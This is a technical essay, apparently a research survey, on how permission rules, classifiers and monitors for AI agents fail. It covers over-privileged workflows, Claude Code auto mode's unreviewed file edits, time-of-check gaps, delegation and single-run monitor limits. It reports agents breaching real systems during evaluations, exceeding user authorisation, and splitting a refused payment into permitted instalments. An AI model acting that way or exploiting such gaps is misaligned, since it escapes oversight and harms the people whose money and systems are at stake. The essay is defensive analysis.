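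*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025), whose current version uses workflows from October 2026, found that 46.3 percent of 12,915 jobs were over-privileged. This figure is not comparable with the 99.8 percent, because it measures something different. A job is a series of steps, many of which run code by outside developers. GitHub assigns permissions to the whole job, so every step can use all of them. *Granite* counted a job as over-privileged if one step would receive a permission that only another step needs. Developers cannot avoid this by declaring exactly what the job requires, because GitHub does not let them set permissions for each step.

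The count also depends on which unused permissions are included. Moazen and colleagues ran 39 of the jobs they had already classified as over-privileged, and 38 had a step that did not use all of the job's permissions. The number fell to 14 when they excluded permissions to read public information. Automated scanners don't settle the count either. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) compared several of them on 596 workflows and found that they reported different kinds and numbers of weaknesses.

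Agent permissions are also hard to set because the right permission depends on the task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. One skill is supposed to draw a graph of the user's work sessions, but it also instructs the agent to collect the user's command history and send it out. In other skills, the same action is appropriate for one request and excessive for another. For example, uploading a report is excessive when the user asked only for a local summary. Wu and colleagues tested whether each suspicious action went beyond the user's request, or whether the agent could complete the task without it. They confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or just under 10 percent.

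These studies measure default settings, the breadth of permissions and unused access. Only some of what they measure goes against what anyone intended, so they don't give a rate of misconfiguration. But they give little reason to assume that a policy layer in ordinary use has rules as tight as those in the invoice agent's table.

### Firewalls and complexity

Network firewalls, which also allow or block actions according to a list of rules, have a longer record of misconfiguration. Wool's *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004) checked the rules of corporate Check Point firewalls (37 of them, according to Lei Wang's slides on the paper) for 12 types of error and found that more complex rule sets tended to have more errors.

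Wool (2009), in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, repeated the study with a larger sample, two vendors and 36 types of error. Firewalls were still poorly configured, and complexity was still associated with errors. Newer software did not seem to help, a finding Wool also reports in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010). He attributes this to the errors being in basic filtering, which had barely changed between versions.

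The correlation does not prove that simplifying the rules would remove the errors, since a long list has more places for a mistake and a complicated network may need a long list. But it is a reason to be wary of adding exceptions. The invoice agent's four rows are easy to check by eye. After two years of exceptions for disputed suppliers, temporary limits and urgent payments, the table might have 60 rows, and nobody may remember why half of them are there.

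### Why companies avoid allow-lists

An allow-list, which names what an agent may do and forbids the rest, would prevent many of these problems. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most thought it more important to restrict an AI system's access than to foresee each possible attack or failure. But only a quarter counted an explicit definition of what an agent may do among their two main controls. It was the least common choice, while instructions and constraints built into the AI itself ranked near the top. Sixty-two percent also agreed that they had deployed AI tools before putting the right safeguards in place.

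Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, says companies start with loose rules because it is hard to say in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to interrupt work that is going well. They plan to tighten the rules once they understand the agent better, but in his experience they rarely do. This is his opinion, not a survey finding, and the survey appears to be sponsored by a vendor. The article names no sponsor, but the only person it quotes is Nandakumara, whose company sells software for limiting which systems can connect to each other.

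His explanation is still plausible. Whoever writes a narrow rule gets complaints when it blocks something, while the harm from a broad rule may never happen or may fall on someone else. Yu and colleagues' Slack results show that the complaints can be justified.

### Two failures in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations in which they could reach the web. Anadolu Agency described the evaluations as misconfigured (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). A review in September found a fourth incident, from January, according to the Indian newspaper Mint.

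This kind of setting matters more in a cybersecurity evaluation than almost anywhere else. The evaluators ask the model to break into something, so they cannot rely on it to hold back, and the boundary of the test environment has to keep the attack away from real targets. On August 31, Anthropic said that it was setting explicit boundaries in its evaluation environments, confirming that sandboxes were properly sealed, and adding monitoring that can intervene in real time. Confirming that a sandbox is sealed takes little work. Before each run, a script inside it can try to contact a harmless outside address, and the evaluation starts only if the attempt fails.

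The other case involved Meta's agent, Muse. In September 2026, the technology reviewer Matt Robb reported that Muse had accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and given the buyer his address for the pickup. Robb then realised that he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, thinking it would still ask him before accepting an offer. According to Mint, Meta said that Muse had not breached any privacy controls and that the company would make the permission prompt clearer. The screen had also displayed the price incorrectly.

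Meta's position and Robb's complaint are compatible, because the setting allowed what Muse did but Robb had not meant to allow it. That makes this a misconfiguration even if all the software worked. Meta had said earlier that month that Muse requires permission for sensitive actions such as sending e-mail or making purchases. A user who chooses "Always" gives that permission once, for actions they have not seen yet. A narrower permission, which let Muse reply to buyers freely but required it to ask before agreeing to a price, would have matched what Robb expected.

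### Generating rules from code

If people write rules badly or not at all, software could write them instead. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AgentBound* for MCP servers, programs that connect agents to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. Many of these servers run with all the permissions of the user who starts them.

In AgentBound, a language model reads a server's source code five times, each time listing the capabilities the server needs, such as reading files or opening network connections. A stronger model merges the five lists, and a container blocks everything not on the merged list. The list contains only general capabilities, so the user still has to approve the particular folder or web address when the server runs. Bühler and colleagues generated lists for 296 popular servers at a total cost of $99.25 in model fees,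 including a second pass for comparison.

The reported accuracy of 80.9 percent comes from asking the developers of 96 servers to check the lists, but 74 percent never answered. The published percentages work out to 17 developers who accepted the list, 4 who rejected it, and 4 who were still discussing it. The 80.9 percent is the 17 acceptances out of 21 final answers. That is too few to conclude much about the other servers, and the developers who replied may not be typical.

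A second, more informative check compared the generated lists with lists that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers. They agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4 percent, but many of these decisions are easy, such as whether a server needs Bluetooth, and only 28 of the 48 lists matched completely. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the model had left out a capability that the researcher included, and in the other 6 it had added one. Omissions are the safer error, because a server that lacks a capability it needs stops working and somebody fixes the list, while an unnecessary capability would go unnoticed.

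A more basic limitation is that the company needs a rule about what a program should do, and source code shows only what it does. AgentBound could work out from a payment tool's code that the tool has to contact the bank, but it could not find the €1,000 limit there, because the company chose that limit. If a server's code is malicious, a list generated from it might well include the capabilities that the attack needs. When Bühler and colleagues tested four public examples of malicious servers, they used lists generated from the original, harmless versions.

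### Testing the rules

The methods software developers use to check the quality of their tests also apply to policies. A rule-coverage test checks whether each rule decides at least one of the test requests. It would catch the denial for the disputed supplier, which no request can reach, and the Slack rule of Yu and colleagues that never took effect. It would not catch the limit of 100000, because any ordinary payment exercises that rule.

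Mutation testing goes further by deliberately changing a rule and checking that at least one test then fails. If the tester doubles the payment limit and every test still passes, no test checks where the limit is. The company can then add two tests at the boundary, one for a payment of €1,000 that the harness should allow and one for €1,001 that it should refuse. With the misread limit in place, the harness allows both payments, so the second test fails and exposes the error.

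This works only if the tests use the tool's unit. Suppose the administrator who wrote the rule also writes the tests, and enters the two amounts as 100000 and 100001. The harness allows the first and refuses the second, as she expects. When the tester doubles the limit, the second test fails, as it should. The tests detect the change to the limit but miss the unit error, because she made the same mistake in both the rule and the tests. A better test, preferably written by someone else, would send a payment to a trial account at the bank and compare the amount that arrives with the written policy.

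Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, ran an experiment that resembles mutation testing. They wrote a policy for agents' tools in three forms: as logical rules for a solver, as ordinary code with risk scores, and as instructions for a language model. With the full set of rules, all three versions gave the correct result in all 20 test scenarios. When they removed the rules about combinations of actions and about tools that behave differently from their descriptions, performance fell substantially. In this small test, the completeness of the rules mattered more than the kind of software that applied them.

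### What a proof can establish

Tests try a limited number of requests, whereas a solver can cover every possible request at once. It takes the rules as logical statements and either proves that no permitted request has some property or returns an example of one that does. The company could use it to check whether the rules permit any single payment above €5,000. If the solver's input specifies that the tool counts in euros, it might return a payment of €99,999 to a registered supplier. Staff in the accounts department could see from this example that something is wrong without understanding the rule.

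Rules that provably meet their specification can still permit requests that the company would want to deny, because the specification itself can be wrong. Let R be the set of requests that the rules permit, S the set that the specification permits, and I the set that the company would want to permit. The solver can prove that R lies within S, but the company needs R to lie within I. That follows if S also lies within I, but the solver can't check this because I isn't written down anywhere. It depends on what people at the company would say if asked about each case.

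In the example, the administrator might write a specification that no payment may exceed 100000. The solver correctly proves that the rule satisfies it for every possible payment, but the agent can still pay out €2 million a day. If a colleague writes the specification separately as "€1,000", and the solver's model includes the tool's unit, the proof fails and the solver produces a payment that the rule allows but the specification forbids. Most of the benefit comes from having the limit stated twice, in different terms and preferably by different people.

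The same problem affects the facts that the rules rely on. The system that Parkinson and colleagues propose would prevent an agent from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside in one session. They suggest checking the software with a model checker, which explores every sequence of requests up to some length and returns any that breaks this guarantee. But the guarantee depends on each tool being labelled correctly. They propose having a language model suggest the labels, then using program analysis to check them against the tool's code, where the code is available. If a tool that can send data out is labelled as unable to, the system would permit the combination it is meant to prevent, even though the model checker's proof would still be valid.

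## How can harm pass between controls that each work as designed?

Suppose the company gives the invoice agent a second tool, which updates a supplier's record when the supplier moves or changes its phone number. The rule for this tool lets the agent edit any field, because the person who wrote the rule was thinking of phone numbers and considered an error in one a minor problem. But the record also holds the supplier's bank details. If a fraudster persuades the agent by e-mail to change these, the next payment meant for that supplier goes to the fraudster. The payment rule allows it, because the supplier is on the list and the amount is under €1,000.

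Each rule looks reasonable on its own. The payment rule relies on the supplier list being correct, and the rule for the records tool has nothing to do with payments. This leaves a coverage gap, a route to an effect that no control checks because each control applies to something else. In Anderson's terms, the payment check is no longer tamper-proof, since the agent can now change the supplier list. The maximum harm is still €20,000 a day, because neither payment limit depends on the list. But the company is much less likely to recover money from a fraudster than from a supplier.

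The company needs to protect the facts a rule relies on as strictly as the rule itself. It could limit the records tool to addresses and phone numbers, and have a person confirm any new bank details with the supplier. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agent harnesses that treats rewriting such facts as a separate category of harm, covering any change to a recipient or to the evidence for an approval. The operator can declare the records involved as protected assets.

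Coverage gaps can also occur even when the agent can't change the rules or the facts they rely on. An approved program may have effects that the check doesn't detect. The check and the system that carries out the request may interpret the request differently, or the situation may change between the check and the action. When several agents and services share the work, information about who requested it may be lost.

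### Effects that the check never sees

If a tool call starts a program, that program can start others, open files and contact outside services without making another tool call. Suppose that after each payment, the payment tool runs a script that uploads the invoice to an outside archive. The invoice agent's table would deny this upload, but the harness never checks the upload because the agent did not propose it.

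This breaks Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked. The remedy is a control at the level where the effect occurs. A sandbox can restrict every process that the approved program starts, and a network allow-list would refuse the connection to the archive no matter which program opened it. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation page *Choose a permission mode* explains that the permission mode determines whether the agent has to ask before an action, and the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs. Neither has any effect inside a remote service, so the service needs its own limits.

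The sandbox must also contain the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the isolation around a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) classifies this as a failure of containment itself.

### File edits in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode has a coverage gap by design. It lets the agent read files freely and sends shell commands, web requests and most other actions to a permission classifier, but edits to files inside the project folder skip the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these edits are exempt because routine coding would otherwise have to wait for the classifier, and because developers can review the edits through version control. By Anderson's reasoning, however, the exemption makes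 the editing tool part of the security mechanism.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests from DevOps, the work of deploying and running software. The requests asked the agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart failing services, or delete outdated files from cloud storage. Most left something unclear, such as which of several similar jobs the user meant. A fixed policy determined which targets the agent was allowed to touch, based on the owner, the ticket number and the environment. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised.

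| Actions | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Share of unsafe actions allowed | Share of safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits, not reviewed (93) | 0 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| All (253) | 27 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Auto mode let through 81 percent of the unsafe actions, which is its false-negative rate. File edits account for 51 of the 115 misses, or 44 percent. Ji and colleagues also report that edits make up 36.8 percent of all 253 actions, including the safe ones. Sending the edits to the classifier might not have helped much. If it had missed unsafe edits at the same 70.3 percent rate as other unsafe actions, the overall false-negative rate would have fallen only to 70.3 percent. Even if it had caught all 51, auto mode would still have allowed 45 percent of the unsafe actions.

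Of the 51 unsafe edits, 49 came from the storage task. When the agent couldn't find the command-line program it expected, it tended to edit a file in the project folder that listed the stored objects. It used the tool that was available, and Ji and colleagues don't think it was trying to avoid review. In the experiment, removing an entry from this file counted as deleting the object. Many real storage services would not react to such an edit, so the size of the gap depends a lot on how the experiment represented those services. But some teams run their infrastructure from files in the project folder, and the invoice company might well keep its supplier list in one.

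Ji and colleagues also made the experiment hard on purpose by placing permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They warn against comparing their result with the 17 percent that Anthropic measured on 52 dangerous actions from its employees' real sessions. They ran each request once and used another model, Claude Opus, to judge the actions. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44. Overall, auto mode made a small difference. The agent completed 32.8 percent of the tasks safely with it and 29.7 percent with no permission checks.

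Anthropic has changed auto mode since the April test, but apparently not the exemption for edits. By August, it had added a class of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve and given the classifier more information about code repositories. The announcement describes auto mode as sending each tool call to a classifier, which would include edits, but it lists no changes to how edits are handled. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October study of a different approval method, ran version 2.1.288 of Claude Code and notes that file operations already allowed in the working folder skip the classifier. The 81 percent figure may no longer be accurate because the classifier has changed, but these edits still seem to bypass it.

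The gap also affects more people. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Auto mode doesn't automatically approve writes to certain protected locations, and users can narrow the gap further with their own deny rules, which apply in every mode. For example, a team that keeps operational records in its project folder can forbid the agent to edit them.

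### Two readings of the same request

The classifier also missed 64 unsafe actions that it did review. One likely reason is that it has less information about a command than the system that executes it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, because Anthropic wanted to keep injected text away from it. When the agent cancels a job, the cluster has a record of who owns the job, but the classifier may have only the job's identifier. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier judges a command by how broad it looks. Auto mode missed 94.4 percent of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6 percent when the request was broadest, although part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks.

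Fixed rules can have the same problem. Suppose a payment call contains a supplier's name and an account number. The harness checks that the name is on the supplier list, but the bank pays whoever holds the account. If the account belongs to someone else, the bank pays someone other than the payee the harness approved.

The check did run, so the unmet requirement is that the mechanism be small enough to verify. The check's decision is right only if the payment tool and the bank interpret the request as the check does, so their interpretation must be verified too.

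The remedy is to interpret the request once. The harness can take only the supplier's name from the model, look up the account number itself, check the resulting record, and pass that record to the payment tool. Jin and colleagues' harness already starts by turning each call into a standard record. The tool then has to act on this record rather than the model's original text.

This is harder when the check has to recognise a piece of information. AGATE compares fragments of outgoing text with text from registered sources to catch data that should not leave. Zhang and colleagues report that a rewritten parameter got past their gate, and that 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios had at least one denial. The same information can be written in many ways, and whether a text is damaging can depend on where it appears.

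A classifier seems to work better with more information about the system it protects. For example, uploading code is routine if the destination is the company's private repository but a leak if it is public, so auto mode's classifier now checks which it is. Anthropic made this kind of change after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared a set of attacks that had succeeded. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, counting both the shared set and another that Anthropic never had access to.

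### Changes between the check and the action

A correct decision can be out of date by the time the action runs. Suppose ten sessions of the invoice agent run at once, and the company has made 19 payments so far today. Each session checks that the count is below 20, and then all ten pay, bringing the total to 29. The maximum harm rises from €20,000 to €29,000, even though the rule is correct and each session read an accurate count. In general, with a daily limit of L payments and k sessions that can each have one payment in progress, the day's total can reach L − 1 + k.

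Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Anderson's requirement that the check is always invoked was again not met, because nobody checked the state when the money moved. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of any scheme that remembers the result of an earlier check. For the payment count, the remedy is to combine the check and the deduction into one indivisible step. The harness reserves one of the day's 20 payments before it calls the payment tool, and no other session can reserve the same one.

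The delay is longer when a person has to approve an action, since the answer may take hours. AGATE ties each approval to one session and to the exact arguments of the call, sets an expiry time, and limits the number of uses. If the agent changes the recipient or the amount after approval, it needs a new one. The gate deducts a use when it allows the call, before the tool runs, so a payment that then fails still counts as a use. This is inconvenient but safer than deducting the use afterward.

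Even when an approval covers a call's exact arguments, the facts they refer to can change before the call runs. A person might approve a payment of €640 to a supplier identified by its customer number, and someone might then change the supplier's bank details. The call is identical to the one the person approved, but the money goes to a different account. To prevent this, the approval would have to include the account number, or lapse whenever the supplier's record changes.

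Sometimes the check can be repeated just before the action. Auto mode's classifier, for example, now receives the current status of the repository before a command that could discard a developer's uncommitted work. This shortens the delay between the check and the action but doesn't remove it.

### Losing track of who asked

Anderson's reference monitor works only if it can identify the user behind each request, and the user's identity can get lost when agents pass work to each other. This can produce Hardy's confused deputy problem with a longer chain of deputies. Suppose a trainee who may read invoices but not authorise payments asks an office assistant agent to sort out an overdue invoice. The assistant passes the job to the invoice agent, which pays it. The invoice agent accepts work from the assistant, the payment service accepts requests from the invoice agent, and the bank accepts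 the company's credential. Each correctly checks its immediate caller, but none of them checks whether the trainee may authorise a payment.

The purpose of the work can be lost in the same way when an agent delegates. In Claude Code, an agent can hand part of its task to a subagent, where the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Any action in that instruction then appears to have been authorised by the user. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the moment of delegation, when it can still compare the instruction with the user's request.

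The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes, because injected text may have misled the subagent while it worked. This time it reviews everything the subagent did. But the classifier can only attach a warning to the result, and any harmful action that got past the earlier checks has already happened.

A more general remedy is attenuated delegation, in which authority can stay the same or narrow each time it is passed on, but never grow. The last service in the chain can therefore do nothing on the person's behalf that the person could not do. Because the trainee has no authority to make payments, no agent acting for the trainee can receive it, and the payment service refuses the request.

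Suppose the request comes from a clerk who may approve payments of up to €5,000. The invoice agent might receive authority to pay registered suppliers up to €1,000 each. It would pass the payment tool a token for a single payment of €640, to one supplier, within the next ten minutes. Someone who stole this token could do little with it. This works only if the payment service refuses any request without such a token. If the service still accepts the company's general credential, the agent can bypass all these limits.

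### What the standards supply

No single standard provides all of this. NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) analyses which existing and emerging standards apply to agents. It warns against giving an agent a person's password, since the service then can't tell whether the agent or the person acted, and against long-lived keys, which work for anyone who obtains them. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identity, bound to the user or system that operates it, and short-lived credentials valid only for a particular service. For chains of calls, it points to Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification that carries the authorisation from one call to the next and helps ensure that it narrows along the way.

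AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, standardises how an enforcement point requests a decision from a separate policy service. With it, the invoice agent's harness and the payment service could apply the same policy even if different companies built them, though AuthZEN doesn't determine what that policy should be.

WIMSE is a working group at the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is defining credentials that programs in different systems can use to prove their identity to each other. The payment service could use them to verify that its caller is the invoice agent, but not that anyone had authorised the payment.

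OWASP, a software security non-profit, has published an Agent Control Standard, which Bhushan describes as a set of standard hooks in the software around an agent where policy checks can run. The company can use a hook to check the trainee's authority, but the check still needs the information that the trainee made the request.

Bhushan, who designs authorisation systems for companies, says companies have to connect these pieces themselves. He wants every action to come with proof of who authorised it and through which delegations. He would also keep long-lived secrets away from the model and have a separate gateway add a short-lived credential only after the policy check succeeds. This might be practical inside one company, but NIST expects more difficulty with consumers, who often give an agent their own login. A shop or bank may then be unable to tell the agent from its owner, and it has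 no chain of delegation to examine. Work on credentials that would tie a consumer's agent to its owner is still at an early stage.

Narrowing authority at every hop also leaves some problems unsolved. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation can branch and merge. If the clerk and the trainee both give work to the same agent, it must keep their permissions apart so that it doesn't use the clerk's authority for the trainee's task. Branching can also raise the total that agents may spend. An agent that may pay up to €1,000 at a time could divide its work among ten subagents and give each the same limit. None of them has more authority than the agent that created it, but together they can pay out €10,000 at once. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such totals among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

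## Can every action be permitted and the whole still break the policy?

Suppose the company also requires a person to approve any invoice above €1,000. A registered supplier sends an invoice for €5,000, and the agent proposes to pay it. The harness blocks the payment because it is over the limit. The agent reads the refusal and proposes a payment of €1,000 instead, then four more. The supplier is on the list, each payment is within the limit, and the company has made only a few payments that day, so the harness allows all five. The agent has paid the whole invoice without anyone's approval.

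This is a composition failure, where each action is permitted on its own but the actions together break the policy. The payment check examined every payment and applied its rule correctly, unlike cases where an effect falls between two controls and neither checks it. The agent doesn't have to be malicious or under attack, because its task is to pay the invoice and instalments are an obvious thing to try after a refusal.

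The harness can catch this if it keeps a record of earlier payments. It allows a new payment only if the total paid against the invoice, including that payment, would be at most €1,000, and otherwise asks a person. The first €1,000 goes through, but the second payment needs approval. To hold back the first as well, the harness would need the full amount of the invoice from a record that the agent cannot edit.

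Deciding which payments belong together is harder. If the harness groups them by the invoice number in the tool call, the agent can keep its instalments separate by numbering them 118-A to 118-E. If the harness adds up everything paid to one supplier in a day, it stops two genuine invoices of €600 but misses five instalments paid on different days. AGATE, the gate that Zhang and colleagues built, has the same difficulty. It records requests and asks for new approval when one repeats, and it detects repeats mostly by comparing the tool and the target. Zhang and colleagues concede that this can treat legitimate repeats as suspicious and miss two requests that do the same thing in different terms.

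### What a monitor can learn from one run

A trace is the sequence of actions in one run of a system. In one trace, the invoice agent might read the mailbox, read the supplier list, pay €1,000, and then pay €1,000 again. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a trace as it unfolds and stop the run before a violation. He called such mechanisms execution monitors and included reference monitors and firewalls among them. A policy layer that refuses a call and lets the agent continue is not materially different from an execution monitor.

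An execution monitor can record every earlier step of the run, but it has no information about later steps or about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties. A safety property rules out some bad event, and every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no later action can put right. The rule about large invoices is a safety property because once the agent has made a second €1,000 payment on an unapproved invoice, nothing it does afterward makes the trace compliant.

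By contrast, "every supplier gets paid eventually" is not a safety property. However long the agent has delayed, it might still pay later, so no finite trace proves a violation. Schneider makes this point about access to a shared resource and notes that a maximum waiting time turns the requirement into a safety property.

A monitor can need very little memory. One of Schneider's examples is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and then blocks all further messages. Basin et al. (2012) note more generally that access control that depends on earlier actions belongs to this enforceable class.

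Schneider also showed that execution monitors running side by side enforce all of their policies at once. In the example of the five payments, the harness did enforce both of its limits, €1,000 a payment and 20 payments a day, but even together those limits don't cover the size of an invoice. Somebody has to write a separate rule for that, and Ravindran and Deochake found that performance fell when they removed such rules about combinations.

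In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a running-total monitor on a live agent that used the open-weight model Qwen3-30B. Each disclosure in the agent's calendar task was permitted on its own, but the user had consented to only a limited amount of disclosure overall.

| Guard | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the stated purpose | 20 of 60 |
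| Adds up disclosures and refuses any beyond the limit | 0 of 60 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The third guard also blocked nothing in 120 control runs. Its perfect score is unsurprising, because it enforced the same limit that defined a failure. Pandey and colleagues take the score to show only that the guard worked as built. The second row is more informative, because checking the purpose of each action did little or nothing to control the total, even though it seems a sensible precaution. How much this matters depends on the model, since an agent running on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

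### A policy that no single run can break

Some policies are conditions on a set of traces rather than on each trace separately. Suppose the company promises its suppliers that it will pay invoices within ten days on average. Paying one invoice after fifteen days does not by itself keep or break this promise, because the average also depends on the other invoices.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider call policies of this kind hyperproperties. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, so anyone can judge a trace by checking whether it is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it applies to everything a system might do, taken together. Service-level agreements such as the ten-day average can be hyperproperties, and so can secure information flow, the requirement that what outsiders observe does not depend on secrets.

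Schneider had already explained why an execution monitor can't enforce information-flow policies. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor can only check the run that happened.

Pandey and colleagues illustrate this with a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when they are free or busy. The assistant can read the whole calendar, including why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers colleagues slot 10. In another, the same slot holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, so each offer is accurate and permitted. But a colleague who has worked out how the assistant chooses can infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview.

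The user allowed the offer to depend on whether a slot is free, but not on why another slot is busy. Pandey and colleagues write this as a condition on a set S of runs. For every two runs t and t′ in S:

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the declared purpose and other non-sensitive inputs, and hi(t) is the sensitive context, in this case the full calendar. D picks out the part of that context that the purpose allows the assistant to use, which is the free and busy times. The assistant's disclosure is obs(t), and α keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient. If two runs have the same non-sensitive inputs and the same authorised view of the calendar, their disclosures must match in those parts. The two runs above satisfy everything to the left of the arrow, but their disclosures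 differ, so the pair violates the condition.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that observes one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this condition. For any run t, we can imagine an agent that can produce only t. The condition then compares t with itself, and a disclosure always matches itself, so this agent complies and flagging t would be a false alarm. Since t could be any run, the monitor can't flag anything, including the runs of an assistant that does leak.

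A more capable model in the monitor would not help, because the proof depends only on which runs the monitor can observe. But the result rules out only a monitor with no false alarms, and a useful monitor might raise only a few. For example, it could flag every offer of slot 11 when the calendar contains a confidential interview. That would catch the leaking assistant, but it would also flag some honest assistants that chose slot 11 for another reason.

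A single-run monitor can also enforce most of an agent's policy. Pandey and colleagues divide the policy into five parts: intent, purpose, the origin of data, consent and delegation. The main forms of all but purpose are conditions on single runs, so a monitor with the right information can enforce them. It can also enforce the purpose condition if the rules leave the agent no choice. For example, if the assistant must always offer the earliest free slot, the free and busy times determine the offer, and a monitor can check it in a single run.

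### When the agent's choices are random

A language model may offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in another with the same calendar, so a difference between two runs does not prove a leak. For such an agent, Pandey and colleagues replace the condition with a statistical one. Given the free and busy times, the probability of each offer must not depend on the reasons for the busy times.

One run cannot settle this either, since an assistant could make any given offer whether it uses the reasons or ignores them. Comparing more runs provides more evidence but never certainty. Suppose an assistant offers slot 10 in 50 percent of runs when the busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and in 60 percent when it holds an interview. A standard significance test at the 5 percent level would need nearly 400 runs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

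### Nine judges and an audit

Pandey and colleagues also tested whether language models could recognise the leak. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the scheduling assistant's actions one by one in ten versions of the scenario, three times each. Eight never blocked any of these actions. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in 3 of its 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 trials with a harmless assistant. All nine blocked an openly harmful action, forwarding data to an outsider, every time, so general permissiveness does not explain why they missed the leak.

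When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials, but Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in only 17. Detecting the leak therefore requires access to the second run, but that access is not always enough.

The first result was almost inevitable, because the researchers built the scenario so that no single action looked wrong. The second shows that most current models can spot the difference when someone shows them the right pair. It doesn't show that they would make good monitors, because the published results don't include how often the models flagged harmless pairs, and a judge that objected to every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30.

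In a separate experiment, Pandey and colleagues looked for the leak in a real model's behavior. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling agent in 80 episodes, holding the free and busy times fixed and changing only the hidden reason. They found no leak, with an upper limit of 3.7 percent per episode on the 95 percent confidence interval. A per-episode rate is an awkward measure here, because no single episode can contain this failure. In two smaller tests of 10 episodes each, the agent also ignored an injected instruction and stayed within a narrow consent.

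Their first analysis of the scheduling data found a statistically significant leak that persisted across random seeds. When they read the outputs, they saw that the agent had offered the same slots in both cases. Their software was counting a word that happened to appear more often in one of them. In terms of the condition, they had used the wrong α. Anyone who compares runs has to decide which differences matter, and a wrong choice can produce a convincing false alarm.

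The other evidence in the paper is more limited. Pandey and colleagues found the scheduling example with a solver, which searches a formal model of the tools for the shortest permitted run, or pair of runs, that breaks the policy. They checked the solver against exhaustive search, but only on models small enough to enumerate, and the tasks were synthetic. They also reproduced the example in LangGraph, a common agent framework, where a guard on each action gave identical verdicts in both runs. These tests do not measure how often assistants in real offices would make such choices.

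They also rated six guardrails against eight types of failure without running the software, crediting each guardrail with the strongest monitoring its published design would support. CaMeL covers five types, and Fides and SAFEFLOW, two systems that label data and track where it goes, cover seven. None of the six compares runs, so none covers the calendar leak. Having a person approve each tool call covers none of the eight, because the rating assumes that the approver knows nothing about what the user wants. That seems too harsh when the approver is the user who wrote the request. The ratings for the other guardrails are upper limits, and a bug could make the real coverage worse.

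### Tracking where data goes

Cumulative limits work for quantities such as money or the number of disclosures, but they are less useful when the harm comes from one piece of information in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent whose written maintenance instructions are to read a "deployment check" value from a file and put it in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address system. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's password, and whoever controls the domain can read the record. In tests without AGATE, agents on two platforms carried out a harmless version of this task.

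Combinations of permitted actions that break a policy are probably common. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. That study was designed to find multi-tool vulnerabilities, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

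AGATE can catch this by comparing outgoing text with registered sources. The comparison relies on provenance records, which show where each piece of content came from and include fingerprints of short passages, 12 characters long in the current version. If AGATE finds the value from the file in the DNS request, it can refuse the request even though the agent is allowed to use the DNS tool.

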